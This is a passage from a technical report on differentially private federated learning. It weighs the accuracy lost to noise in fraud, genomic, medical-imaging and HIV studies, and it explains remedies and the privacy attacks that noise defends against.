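| Local-only, no noise | 0.643 | 0% |

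Lowering ε from 50 to 10 reduces the score by only 0.010 because it requires little extra noise. A rough calculation for 100 passes over 200,000 records in batches of 64 gives a noise multiplier of about 0.4 at ε = 50, 0.5 at ε = 10 and 1.0 at ε = 1. These banks would therefore have little reason to accept an ε of 50. Clipping may also explain part of the first drop, from 0.920 to 0.889, but Roth and colleagues report no run with clipping alone.

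The local-only score comes from a run of only 20 rounds, but this matters little. The shared model without noise gained 0.017 from the extra 80 rounds. If the local models had gained as much, the shares would be 84% at ε = 10 and 50% at ε = 1.

The gaps in each bank's training data matter more. Roth and colleagues created four types of fraud: payments made far from the customer's usual location, large payments from new accounts, payments from long-dormant accounts, and unusually frequent activity. The scores average over all four types, including any missing from a bank's own data. After joining federated training without noise, banks scored above 0.94 on the types they lacked.

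If a real bank's local model scored 0.80 instead of 0.643, the share kept would be 66% at ε = 10, and the shared model would be slightly worse than the local one at ε = 1. Before relying on the 85%, a bank should recalculate it with its own local model's score in place of 0.643.

The simulation was also easier than real fraud detection because the fraudsters never adapted to the model. Roth and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated each run, so the 0.010 difference between ε = 50 and ε = 10 could be partly due to chance.

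### What a lower F1 costs a bank

Roth and colleagues point out that at high volumes, even a drop of 0.04 in F1 measurably affects how much fraud a bank catches and how many false alarms it raises. F1 can be written as

2 × frauds caught / (2 × frauds caught + false alarms + frauds missed).

In this invented example, a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs the bank $500, and each false alarm costs $10 to check. If the model makes equal numbers of the two errors, the scores above translate as follows.

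| Model | Frauds missed per day | False alarms per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no noise | 400 | 400 | $204,000 |
| Shared, ε = 10 | 605 | 605 | $309,000 |
| Shared, ε = 1 | 1,045 | 1,045 | $533,000 |
| Local-only | 1,785 | 1,785 | $910,000 |

The drop of 0.041 in F1 raises the number of missed frauds by half. The noise at ε = 10 costs this bank about $105,000 a day compared with a shared model without noise, but the noisy model still saves it about $600,000 a day compared with not joining the shared training.

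The cost also depends on which kind of error increases. If the whole drop to 0.879 came from missed frauds, the bank would miss 766 a day, and the noise would cost it about $183,000. If the drop all came from false alarms, there would be 866 of them, and the noise would cost less than $5,000. A bank should therefore compare how many frauds each model catches within the number of alarms its staff can check each day.

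F1 also counts every fraud equally, whatever the amount. The average payment was about $25,000 at one simulated bank and $1.77 million at another. For banks that differ this much, the value of the fraud caught is a better measure than the number of frauds caught.

### When a payment network and banks hold different columns

The five simulated banks recorded the same kinds of information about different payments. In practice, a payment network may hold the details of a transfer, while the sender's and receiver's banks hold the details of the two accounts. Khan, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Fed-RD*, developed a method for this case. It computes a prediction in three steps:

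1. The payment network's model turns the details of a transaction into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. The two banks use a shared account model to do the same for the sender's and receiver's accounts.
3. A final model combines the three embeddings, either side by side or by adding them up, and predicts whether the transaction is suspicious. The party that knows which past transactions were suspicious trains this model.

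Noise reduces accuracy more in this arrangement. In DP-SGD, a bank adds noise to a gradient that combines many payments. An embedding describes a single transaction or account, so no other records help hide it. An account also contributes an embedding every time training uses one of its transactions, and the privacy loss adds up.

Khan and colleagues protect individual values with Gaussian noise. For sums, they use a method that also works with cryptography:

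1. Each party takes its value x, which lies between −C and C, and flips b weighted coins that land heads with probability 1/2 + βx/C.
2. The parties use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a total without showing each other their inputs, to add up the heads.
3. They convert the total into an estimate of the sum, which is correct on average.

Using more coins (a larger b) or a larger β makes the estimate more accurate but weakens privacy. When the final model adds up the embeddings, each sum has only three terms, so only two other terms mask each one.

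Khan and colleagues report that accuracy fell only slightly on realistic synthetic data as they strengthened the privacy settings. Their ε can't be compared with the ε per payment in the five-bank simulation, because it covers different releases. The baseline also differs, because a payment network that stays out would still have its own columns for every transaction. It should therefore compare the shared model with one trained on those columns alone.

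### Medical data with small losses

Health researchers have tested record-level protection with far fewer records per site than the simulated banks had. Sim, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a model to identify a coronavirus's variant from its genome in *CoVnita, an end-to-end privacy-preserving framework for SARS-CoV-2 classification*. In most settings, eight parties held 2,000 sequences each, and the protected unit was one sequence. The model was a logistic regression with 15 features and 128 parameters.

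| Variants held by each party | Accuracy without noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 87.3% | 87.6% | 71.6% |
| 2 of 8 | 94.6% | 94.3% | 77.6% |
| 4 of 8 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 82.7% |
| All 8 | 98.4% | 95.2% | 69.1% |
| 2 to 4 of 4, split by continent among six parties | 99.4% | 93.8% | 33.8% |

The first three rows are averages over 100 random ways of distributing the variants. The other two each come from a single distribution.

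Sim and colleagues report no local-only scores, but they can be estimated for the first three rows. All eight variants were equally common in the test data, so a party that trained alone on one variant could get at most 12.5% of the test right. The limit is 25% for two variants and 50% for four. Even at ε = 0.1, these parties therefore kept at least 79%, 76% and 68%, respectively, of the accuracy gained by training together.

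Parties that held all eight variants had much less to gain. A model trained on the pooled data reached 98.6% accuracy, and a party with 2,000 sequences covering every variant could probably come close to that alone. A shared model with 95.2% accuracy at ε = 1 would then be less accurate than the party's own.

The split by continent did worst at ε = 0.1, with an accuracy of 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four variants. Sim and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of the data, which left some parties with few sequences of some variants. The stated ε covers only the training, since they describe no noise for the earlier step in which the parties jointly chose the 15 features.

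In *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022) trained a model to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images from four real hospitals, each with 199 to 267 images. The privacy guarantee covered individual images, with a stated ε of 2.90.

| Test images from | Local-only, average | Shared, no noise | Shared, with noise | Share of the gain kept |
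|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four hospitals | 67.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Three other hospitals | 62.2% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 71% |

The averages don't show the differences between hospitals. One hospital's local model was 70.1% accurate on the outside images, and the noisy shared model scored only 0.6 points higher, so that hospital kept 15% of its gain from shared training.

The small test sets make the finding of no accuracy loss on the hospitals' own images less certain. Each hospital had only about 44 test images, so one extra error lowers its score by more than two points. In further tests, a model with more noise scored 83.2% and one with less noise scored 78.2%, which suggests that chance or the training settings affected the scores more than the noise did. Adnan and colleagues averaged three runs for the outside images.

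The privacy guarantee was probably weaker than stated. The settings list a training set of 705 images, the total for all four hospitals. Each hospital trained on only about 160 to 214, so each of its images entered the random batches much more often than that total implies. A similar calculation using the size of each hospital's own training set gives an ε of roughly 5 to 7.

### Medical data where noise removed the benefit

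*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller sites. It used a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities to train a 9,857-parameter network to predict from the questionnaire who would test positive for HIV. Each city was one site, with 59 to 127 training records. Each man had one record, so record-level protection also protected the person.

Each model's score is its AUC averaged over five runs, and an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The reported ε is for the smallest city, where it was highest.

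| Model | AUC | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.565 | 0% |
| Shared, no noise | 0.628 | 100% |
| Shared, ε = 47 | 0.647 | 130% |
| Shared, ε = 22 | 0.629 | 102% |
| Shared, ε = 8 | 0.553 | −19% |
| Shared, ε = 4 | 0.524 | −65% |

Shares above 100% reflect the clipping, which improved this model, rather than the noise. With clipping but no noise, the model scored 0.651. Adding noise lowered the score by 0.022 at ε = 22 and by 0.098 at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the difference from the local-only models was small enough to be chance, so the noise removed the benefit of joining but did not clearly make joining harmful.

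The average AUC at ε = 8 also does not show how unpredictable the model had become. In five runs with the same settings, the share of HIV-positive men it flagged ranged from 12% to 73%, so a clinic that trained the model once would not know where in that range its model fell.

In an earlier version of their study, Rahman and colleagues wrongly blamed differential privacy when every private model scored near 0.53. They later ran the same training with clipping but no noise, and it scored about the same, 0.534. The cause was a learning rate that was too low. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 brought the model with the least noise to 0.650 at the same ε. Training with clipping but no noise is a useful check before attributing a large loss to the noise.

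Large image networks also did badly. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* divides breast scans among eight simulated sites with 847 to 3,247 images each. Its privacy guarantee covers single images, and it reports one run per setting and no scores for networks trained at one site alone. With noise, the best network's accuracy at telling benign from malignant tumours fell from 88% to 68%. When the networks also had to recognise normal scans, the best one's accuracy fell from 84% to 55%.

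With noise, DenseNet-121 had probably stopped telling normal images from abnormal ones, although its accuracy at detecting any abnormality was 83.6%, compared with 98.5% without noise. Across 20 combinations of clipping length and noise, its accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 84.5%, and its F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed between 0.77 and 0.78. A model that calls every image abnormal would get almost exactly these scores if 84% of the test images were abnormal. The paper says that only about two thirds of the images are abnormal, but in that case an accuracy of 84% would imply an F1 above 0.8, which is higher than the reported scores.

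The privacy level is also unclear. The abstract gives an ε below 1, while the main text estimates about 270 by one method and 30,250 by another. The printed algorithm adds noise of standard deviation 2C to the average gradient of 32 images, which is 32 times as much as DP-SGD would add at z = 2. If the program did this too, the noise could explain the poor results, and ε would be at most about 10. The paper's data statement also links to a collection of tissue images instead of ultrasound scans. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy remains at any particular ε.

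*Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Banse, Kreischer and Oliva i Jürgens, 2024), a student project, reports a test on 96 patient records spread over ten simulated hospitals. The model's accuracy did not improve during training even at ε = 100, though the students did not tune the training settings.

### What separates small losses from large ones

The number of records at a site directly affects ε. Rahman and colleagues calculated what ε would be at sites of different sizes if they all used a noise multiplier of 0.8 and the same batch size and number of passes over the data.

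| Records at the site | ε |
|---|---|
| 59 | 93 |
| 250 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |

If all organisations use the same noise multiplier, the people in the smallest dataset get the weakest protection. A group that reports a single ε should report the one for the organisation with the smallest dataset.

Merging small sites into larger ones lowers ε but does not necessarily improve the model. When Rahman and colleagues divided the same people at random into two sites instead of 13, ε fell from 66 to 25, but the AUC also fell, from 0.648 to 0.628. This is probably because each site still used batches of about 32 records, so averaging across two sites instead of 13 cancelled out less of the noise.

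For rare events such as fraud, the total number of records can be misleading. Suppose a site has n records, of which m belong to the rare class. After clipping, the rare records can move the average gradient by at most mC/n, while the noise on the average is zC/n. The ratio of noise to signal for the rare class is therefore at least

z/m,

which does not depend on n. Adding a million legitimate payments does not make the frauds any easier to learn through the noise.

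This suggests comparing the number of rare records with d/ε² as a rough test. In a model with d parameters, privacy error exceeds sampling error when the total number of records is below d/ε². No theorem justifies using the number in the rare class instead, but the comparison fits the experiments fairly well. The table assumes 5,000 parameters for the fraud model, whose exact size depends on its number of inputs. The virus rows are for parties that held all eight variants, and the HIV losses are measured against training with clipping but no noise.

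| Experiment | ε | d/ε² | Records per site in the rare class | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 50 | about 1,000 | 0.041 (F1) |
| Fraud | 1 | 5,000 | about 1,000 | 0.129 (F1) |
| Virus variants | 1 | 128 | 250 | 0.032 (accuracy) |
| Virus variants | 0.1 | 12,800 | 250 | 0.293 (accuracy) |
| HIV | 22 | 20 | 4 to 34 | 0.022 (AUC) |
| HIV | 8 | 154 | 4 to 34 | 0.098 (AUC) |

In each experiment, the accuracy loss was small when d/ε² was below or close to the number of rare records, and several times larger when d/ε² was well above it. The smallest ultrasound network had 3.4 million parameters, so even at ε = 10 its d/ε² would be 34,000, more than ten times the number of images at the largest site.

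The evidence on model size alone is mixed. Rahman and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with only 52 parameters on the HIV data. At ε = 22, its AUC was 0.041 lower than with clipping alone, while the AUC of the network with 9,857 parameters fell by 0.022. Both ended up with an AUC of about 0.63. The formula predicts a clear advantage for the smaller model, which did not appear here, so a bank should test both small and large models on its own task.

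### Effects on minority groups

The ratio z/m applies to any small group whose records follow a different pattern from the rest, such as customers from one country or patients with an unusual form of a disease. Noise that barely affects the overall score can keep the model from learning that pattern. Giving their records more weight in training helps only up to a point, because clipping limits each record's contribution to C whatever its weight.

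Rahman and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the 13 cities. Without noise, the share of HIV-positive men the model flagged differed by 47 percentage points between the best and worst cities. With noise at ε = 93, the gap was 48 points. They consider the comparison inconclusive because each city had only 4 to 35 positive cases in the test data.

The comparison was unlikely to find any harm, because the noise at ε = 93 had no measurable effect on the overall AUC either. The researchers did not examine groups within cities, such as migrants or men with less education, and they warn that small groups may lose disproportionately more accuracy. The studies of fraud, virus variants and medical images did not compare the noise's effect across groups of people. The experiments therefore do not show whether a small average loss is spread evenly.

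A bank can check this by training the model with and without noise and comparing the share of frauds each version catches in every customer group. The comparison needs enough fraud cases in each group. If the model catches 60% of the frauds in a group with 30 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a serious decline could go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 cases. For smaller groups, the bank could combine several months of data.

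## Reducing the accuracy loss

Organisations can recover some of the accuracy lost to noise without weakening the privacy guarantee. The easiest remedies come first below. Recruiting more members and raising ε come last because both require the organisations to give something up.

### Start from a public model and train few parameters

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training fewer parameters reduces the noise. A group can take an existing model trained on public text or images, freeze most of it, and train only a small part on private data. The public training uses none of the privacy budget.

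The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and replaces W with W + BA. With m = n = 1,024 and r = 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers instead of about a million, which makes the noise vector eight times shorter.

LoRA also has a weakness under noise, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, explain. If N_B and N_A are the noise in the two matrices, their product becomes

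(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise. Averaging B and A separately across the organisations adds another error, because the product of the two averages differs from the average of the products BA.

*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) describes FedPower, a method that avoids the averaging error. The server multiplies each participant's B and A, clips the products and averages them. It then splits the average into a new B and A, adding noise during the split. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with six participants and record-level protection.

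| ε | Ordinary LoRA | FedPower |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| 9 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| 6 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 83.5% | 85.2% |

The scores are average accuracies on four language tasks. FedPower lost 4.3 points at ε = 3, less than the previous section's rough test suggests. The trained part has about 790,000 parameters, so d/ε² is about 87,000, more than the number of records any participant held. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that a pretrained model needs to change in only a few directions. Tran and colleagues also tried adding the noise after the split instead of during it, and accuracy at ε = 3 fell to 60.6%.

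Liu, Miao and colleagues tested image models with eight participants, each adding its own record-level noise. Their method trains only one of LoRA's two matrices, A or B, at each step, which avoids the squared noise term. It also smooths the noisy gradients. At ε = 1, their larger model was 74.6% accurate on the image collection CIFAR-100 and 60.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 56.0% and 30.2% for ordinary LoRA. Relaxing ε to 3 added at most 1.3 points, while dividing the image classes more evenly between participants raised accuracy at ε = 3 by 14 and 19 points.

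Pretraining helps less when the model has to learn something new from the private data. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 language models with ten participants. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score was 46.2 without noise and 45.8 at ε = 1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score fell from 50.0 without noise to 27.7 at ε = 6 and 22.7 at ε = 1. The stable MMLU score is weak evidence that private training works, because the model acquired most of that knowledge before fine-tuning. Scoring the public model before fine-tuning as well would show whether private training added anything.

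An organisation that stays out of joint training can fine-tune the same public model alone, without adding noise. The three papers compare joint training methods with each other, so the small accuracy losses they report don't show that joining was worthwhile.

The method also needs suitable public data. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit names language and image recognition as fields where it is feasible (*Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, 2024). It is harder to use for a fraud model because banks rarely publish payment records.

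LoRA does not make it practical to hide a whole organisation, either. With 790,000 parameters, five banks and the settings of the earlier worked example, the noise at ε = 8 would still be about 480 times as long as the longest possible average update. A group this small would have to train far fewer parameters, such as the few dozen in a small final layer.

### Use fewer rounds, larger batches or a single statistic

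At a fixed total ε, adding rounds does not change the ratio of noise to signal as long as the model keeps improving at a steady rate, as in the worked example with five banks. Once improvement slows, the noise grows faster than the signal.

A group can use public or synthetic data to estimate how many rounds accuracy takes to level off, then stop training at that point. In the fraud simulation by Roth and colleagues, the models without noise levelled off within three to five rounds, but the private runs lasted 100 rounds. A shorter run might have lost less accuracy at the same ε.

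Larger batches reduce the noise on the average gradient, which is zC divided by the batch size. The reduction is smaller than this formula suggests, because each record is more likely to be in a larger batch, so z must also be larger. For a bank with 200,000 records, 100 passes and ε = 1, a rough calculation gives z ≈ 1.0 for batches of 64 and z ≈ 3.1 for batches of 1,024. The noise per step falls from 0.016C to 0.003C. But averaging 16 steps with batches of 64, which process the same number of records, would reduce the noise to 0.004C, so the larger batch lowers it by only about a fifth more. The reduction is larger at a looser ε, because a batch of 64 still needs z ≈ 0.5 at ε = 10.

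Some groups can avoid repeated joint training by sharing noisy statistics once. Suppose each of five banks counts its frauds in 200 merchant categories and adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every count. Each payment belongs to only one category, so the whole table satisfies record-level protection at ε = 1. The group's total for each category then has noise with a standard deviation of about 3, and every bank can use the totals as an extra column in its local model. However, the table contains only patterns that somebody thought to count. Adding noise once also did little harm in *Fed-IGTD*, but this is weak evidence because the network there did not depend on the noisy statistic.

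### Let each organisation keep its own model

Federated averaging gives every organisation the same model, which may suit none of them well if their data differ. Liu and colleagues, whose 2022 paper argued for record-level protection, recommend a compromise called mean-regularised multi-task learning. Bank k trains its own model w to minimise

F_k(w) + (λ/2)·‖w − w̄‖²,

where F_k is the error on its own records and w̄ is the average of all the banks' models. The second term penalises distance from the average. With λ = 0 each bank trains alone, and a larger λ pulls the models closer together.

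In each round, the aggregator sends out the average model w̄, each bank trains its own model further with DP-SGD and the penalty, and the aggregator updates w̄ from the changes the banks send back. The penalty adds no privacy loss, because w̄ is computed from models that already contain noise.

Liu and colleagues analysed a simple case in which each bank estimates one number. The banks' true values differ, with variance τ² around a common centre. Each bank's own estimate has an error of variance v, which combines sampling error and privacy noise. Averaging K independent estimates divides v by K, but it also mixes in the other banks' different values. The expected squared errors are:

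- v for the bank's own estimate
- v/K + (1 − 1/K)τ² for the average
- v(v + Kτ²)/(K(v + τ²)) for the best compromise, which has λ = v/τ².

The average therefore beats the bank's own estimate when v is larger than τ², whatever the number of banks. For five banks with τ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Error variance v | Own estimate | Average | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no privacy noise) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
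| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

On Liu and colleagues' vehicle data, federated averaging could beat local training only once both used noise, because the noise raised v above τ².

If privacy noise raises v from 0.25 to 1, the best compromise in the table has an error of 0.60, but a bank that trains alone without noise has an error of 0.25. The method therefore makes joining worthwhile here only for a bank that would have to add noise to its local model even if it trained alone.

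A bank that keeps its model in-house can do better by sending out only noisy updates and combining the resulting average with a noise-free estimate from its own records. The formulas Liu and colleagues give for banks with unequal noise then put the error at 0.214, which keeps 89% of the gain the bank would get from joining if nobody added noise. Liu and colleagues require every finished model to be private, but they note that other researchers have studied this arrangement. The in-house model has no privacy guarantee, so the bank must not share it or use it to compute later updates.

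### How partial sharing performed in experiments

Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on four datasets with record-level protection.

| Dataset | Participants | Training records each | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 23 road sensors | 872–1,933 | Tell two types of vehicle apart |
| School | 139 schools | 15–175 | Predict exam scores |
| GLEAM | 38 wearers of smart glasses | 699–776 | Detect whether the wearer is eating |
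| CIFAR-10 | 30 artificial participants | 1,515–1,839 | Recognise objects in images |

With λ tuned, the method did at least as well as both local training and federated averaging, except at the strictest privacy settings. At those settings it needed such a large penalty that training became difficult, and federated averaging could do better. The advantage over both was clearest near ε = 0.5 for Vehicle, 6 for School and 1.5 for GLEAM. Some other methods did worse partly because they used more of the privacy budget, either on extra passes over the data or on sorting the participants into clusters.

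The common alternative is local fine-tuning, in which participants train a shared model and then each continue training alone. On the vehicle data, the accuracy loss from noise grew quickly once local training began, and accuracy could fall to roughly the level of local-only training. This happened whether the switch came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Each local step adds fresh noise, with no updates from other participants to average it with. Fine-tuning beat local-only training in some other tests, including on CIFAR-10.

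These groups were larger than a typical collaboration among a few companies. In an additional test, nine participants held between 45 and 2,685 brain scans each, and each participant's scans came from different equipment. The best λ was close to zero at most values of ε, so the method amounted to local training. It beat both alternatives only in a narrow range around ε = 4, and not by a meaningful amount. Partial sharing is therefore unlikely to help much in a small group whose members have very different data.

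### The prize challenge

The researchers used the method in the US/UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges, a government competition. *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (Liu and Smith, 2023) reports that their team won first place and $100,000 for forecasting a pandemic. The organisers supplied data from a simulated outbreak in Virginia, with 7.7 million people and 186 million contacts, and divided it by region. Entrants had to use 56 days of data to predict who would catch the disease in the next seven.

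Liu's master's thesis, *On Privacy and Personalization in Machine Learning* (2023), gives results for one region with 2.6 million people. The team trained a logistic regression for only two rounds, using inputs that described each person and up to 20 of their contacts. The results are reported as average precision, which measures how well a model ranks infected people above others. Guessing scores 0.27%.

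| ε per person | Average precision | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 3.24% | 100% |
| 245 | 2.25% | 67% |
| 84 | 1.35% | 36% |
| 9.9 | 0.58% | 10% |

The accuracy loss at ε = 9.9 is severe for such a large dataset, partly because one person's data can appear in many neighbours' records, so hiding a person takes much more noise than hiding one record. The infections were also too rare, as with fraud, for a typical batch of 512 people to contain more than a few, which added to the loss.

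The team chose an ε above 500 and treated the noise as a practical defence against attacks rather than a formal guarantee. Liu argues that most people had better protection than the stated ε, because healthy people's gradients were much shorter than the clipping length. In one setting, the stated ε was 84, but Liu estimates an effective value of about 7.9 for healthy people. Infected people, whose health status most needs hiding, benefit least from this effect because their gradients were the longest.

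The win shows that organisations can build a working system this way, but not how much the penalty λ contributed. Liu's table reports results for training within one region, so it shows only how much accuracy is lost to noise.

The team found that simple models were better for this task. With only personal features, logistic regression reached an average precision of 2.05%, compared with 0.33% for a three-layer neural network. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit reports that two other teams in the competition, Scarlet Pets and PPMLHuskies, also trained highly accurate models with differential privacy. It says noise is usually manageable for logistic regression and decision trees, but much harder to manage for large neural networks.

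### Recruit more organisations or accept a larger ε

Increasing the number of organisations from five to ten halves the noise if the noise hides a whole organisation, but reduces it by only 29% if each organisation protects its own records. Each new organisation also needs a contract, receives the shared model and could collude with others.

New members help less if their data differ from those of existing members. In the example above with v = 1 and τ² = 1, doubling the group from five banks to ten lowers the best error from 0.60 to 0.55. Even an unlimited number of banks would lower it only to 0.50. Two banks with similar customers may therefore be more useful than ten with different ones. Different data can be valuable for rare events, however, because a new member may have seen a type of fraud that the others have not.

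A larger ε reduces the noise but weakens privacy. In the fraud simulation, raising ε from 1 to 10 brought most of the benefit, and raising it further to 50 added little. Between ε = 1 and ε = 3, the larger image model of Liu, Miao and colleagues gained little, while their smaller one gained 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. A group should test several values on public or synthetic data and choose the smallest one beyond which accuracy barely improves.

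### The privacy cost of tuning

All the remedies above have settings to choose, such as λ, the clipping length and the learning rate. Teams usually train with many combinations and keep the best result. If they do this on private data, their choice can reveal something about the data, even if they delete the other models.

Liu and colleagues explain that trying a fixed number of settings, h, can multiply ε by h in the worst case. A safer procedure draws the number of trials at random and releases only the best model. If δ = 0, the total ε is a constant multiple of the original ε. If δ is above zero, the total can also grow with the logarithm of the average number of trials.

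Even this procedure can lose more accuracy than it gains. Liu and colleagues simulated it for estimating a mean, trying ten values of λ on average. In some cases, the tuned compromise had a larger error than local training or plain averaging without tuning. Their main experiments did not count the privacy loss from tuning. They searched ten values of λ and six learning rates for their method, but only the six learning rates for the methods without λ. The comparison therefore favours their method, though they say it is unclear whether the choice of λ leaks much in practice.

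In the five-bank example, tuning can erase the advantage. Suppose sampling error contributes 0.25 to v and privacy noise contributes 0.75. If tuning leaves only a third of ε for training, the privacy variance rises ninefold and v becomes 7. Even with the best λ, the error is then 2.1, compared with 1.0 for either simple method at the full ε.

Guessing λ would be better than searching for it. In the same example, a λ that is wrong by a factor of two raises the error only from 0.60 to 0.64, and one that is wrong by a factor of four raises it to 0.74. A bank with a rough estimate of how much the members' data differ could use it to set λ = v/τ².

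Tuning the clipping length has mixed results when the tuning uses part of the privacy budget, ε. Mehmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DP-LAC*, fine-tuned a language model with 1,000 participants and protected each participant's whole dataset. They compared training with a default clipping length and the full ε to training with a tuned length and only the third of ε that remained after tuning. Tuning improved accuracy in four of seven tests, made no difference in one and reduced it in two. On one task, it raised accuracy from 63.9% to 66.8% at ε = 4 but lowered it from 84.6% to 83.0% at ε = 8.

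The paper's own method avoids the search. Participants first vote for a starting length, with noise hiding each vote. The server then shortens the length whenever the model's error on public data falls, which uses no privacy budget. The vote would not work for five banks that want to hide their whole datasets, because at z = 2.7 and with the paper's 27 candidate lengths, noise would often outweigh all five votes. The shortening rule could still work if the banks have suitable public data. *DP-Hype* (2025) also uses private voting to choose settings such as the learning rate, and would have the same problem if the noise had to hide each bank's vote.

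According to *DC-SGD* (2025), most existing work ignores the privacy loss from tuning. A small group of organisations can avoid this loss by choosing its settings on public or synthetic data and fixing them before training begins.

### A checklist for improvements that only weaken the guarantee

Some methods improve accuracy at the same stated ε because that ε now covers less. Before accepting an improvement, a group should ask:

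- Does the noise still hide the same unit? Splitting a hospital into sub-clients reduces the noise but protects only one part of the hospital's data.
- Does ε cover the whole training run? In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), participants share a model's answers to public prompts instead of its parameters, but the privacy loss still adds up over the rounds.
- Against whom does ε hold? Liu, Miao and colleagues state an ε against outsiders. Against the server, their formula multiplies it by √(N/q), where N is the number of participants and q is the share that joins each round. With eight participants and half of them joining, ε = 1 becomes 4.
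- Does the method require more trust? Tran and colleagues rely on an honest server, which sees every update before it adds the noise.
- Does the budget include the preparation? Choosing columns, clipping lengths or λ on private data all count.
- Does the method copy rare records? If a bank includes each fraud ten times, one fraud can move the sum by 10C, so the noise has to grow tenfold to hide it. Liu's team avoided such copying for this kind of reason.
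- Is the public data really public? A validation set taken from customers' records needs protection too, and people in the pretraining data get none.
- Does the guarantee cover every model that leaves the organisation? A model that a bank fine-tuned without noise must stay in-house.

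## What leaks without the noise, and what companies use instead

Noise is worth the lost accuracy only if it prevents a harm that would otherwise be likely. Without noise, members of a small group can learn a lot about each other's data from ordinary updates, and in a group of two, each can calculate the other's update exactly. Even so, ten competing drug companies trained a shared model without noise, and some practitioners say they don't need it.

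### What an attacker can infer

The most basic attack is membership inference, which the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) defines as finding out whether a particular record was in a participant's training data. It works because a model usually fits the records it trained on better than new ones. The attack rarely hurts anyone when the record is one card payment in a bank's data, but it could when it reveals that someone is a patient at an HIV clinic or that a drug company has tested a certain compound. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that membership inference was over 90% accurate on a single company's update.

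Repeated updates make the attack much stronger. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites an attack that combined one participant's updates from many rounds. It identified 25.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. With a single snapshot, it identified 0.18% of the training records, hardly better than guessing.

Reconstruction recovers the record itself. Suppose the model's first layer multiplies the inputs by weights and adds a constant called a bias. For one record x, the gradient for a neuron's weights is e·x and the gradient for its bias is e, where e depends on the model's error. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly. For a batch of records, the same division gives a weighted average of them, so large batches make reconstruction harder.

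Property inference targets facts about a whole dataset, such as a bank's fraud rate. In a logistic regression, the gradient for the bias equals the average predicted probability of fraud minus the actual share of frauds. If the starting model gives every payment a probability of 50% and a bank takes one step using all its records, a bias gradient of 0.495 reveals a fraud rate of 0.5%. Longer local training makes this relationship less exact but doesn't remove it. Kanpak and colleagues note that the part of a linear classifier's update for a class grows with the number of examples of that class.

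Some models leak little about individual records even without noise. Kanpak and colleagues gave an attacker the full model, a linear classifier trained for 200 steps on thousands of examples per class. The attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. A group can therefore lower the risk by training a small model on many records, although this test did not cover properties of the whole dataset, such as the fraud rate.

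### Why small groups leak more

If two banks average their updates, each can double the average and subtract its own update to get the other's. Secure aggregation, which shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates, can't prevent this, because both banks need the result to continue training. In a group of five, each bank can calculate the sum of the other four updates.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, worked out how quickly this exposure falls as a group grows. They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that the sum reveals about one participant's update. For N participants with similar data who each send one gradient per round, the leakage per round is at most

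(r/2) · log₂(N/(N − 1)) bits,

plus a term that shrinks with larger batches. Here r is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. A member can subtract its own update, so for an attacker inside the group N is one lower. The table gives the main term of the formula for each direction.

| Organisations | Bits revealed to the aggregator | Bits revealed to another member |
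|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | the exact update |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Without noise, a bank in a group of five could learn up to about 3,100 bits about another bank's updates over 15 rounds if the banks' gradients vary in 1,000 directions. Noise that hides a whole bank at ε = 8 would limit the leakage about all five banks together to 38 bits.

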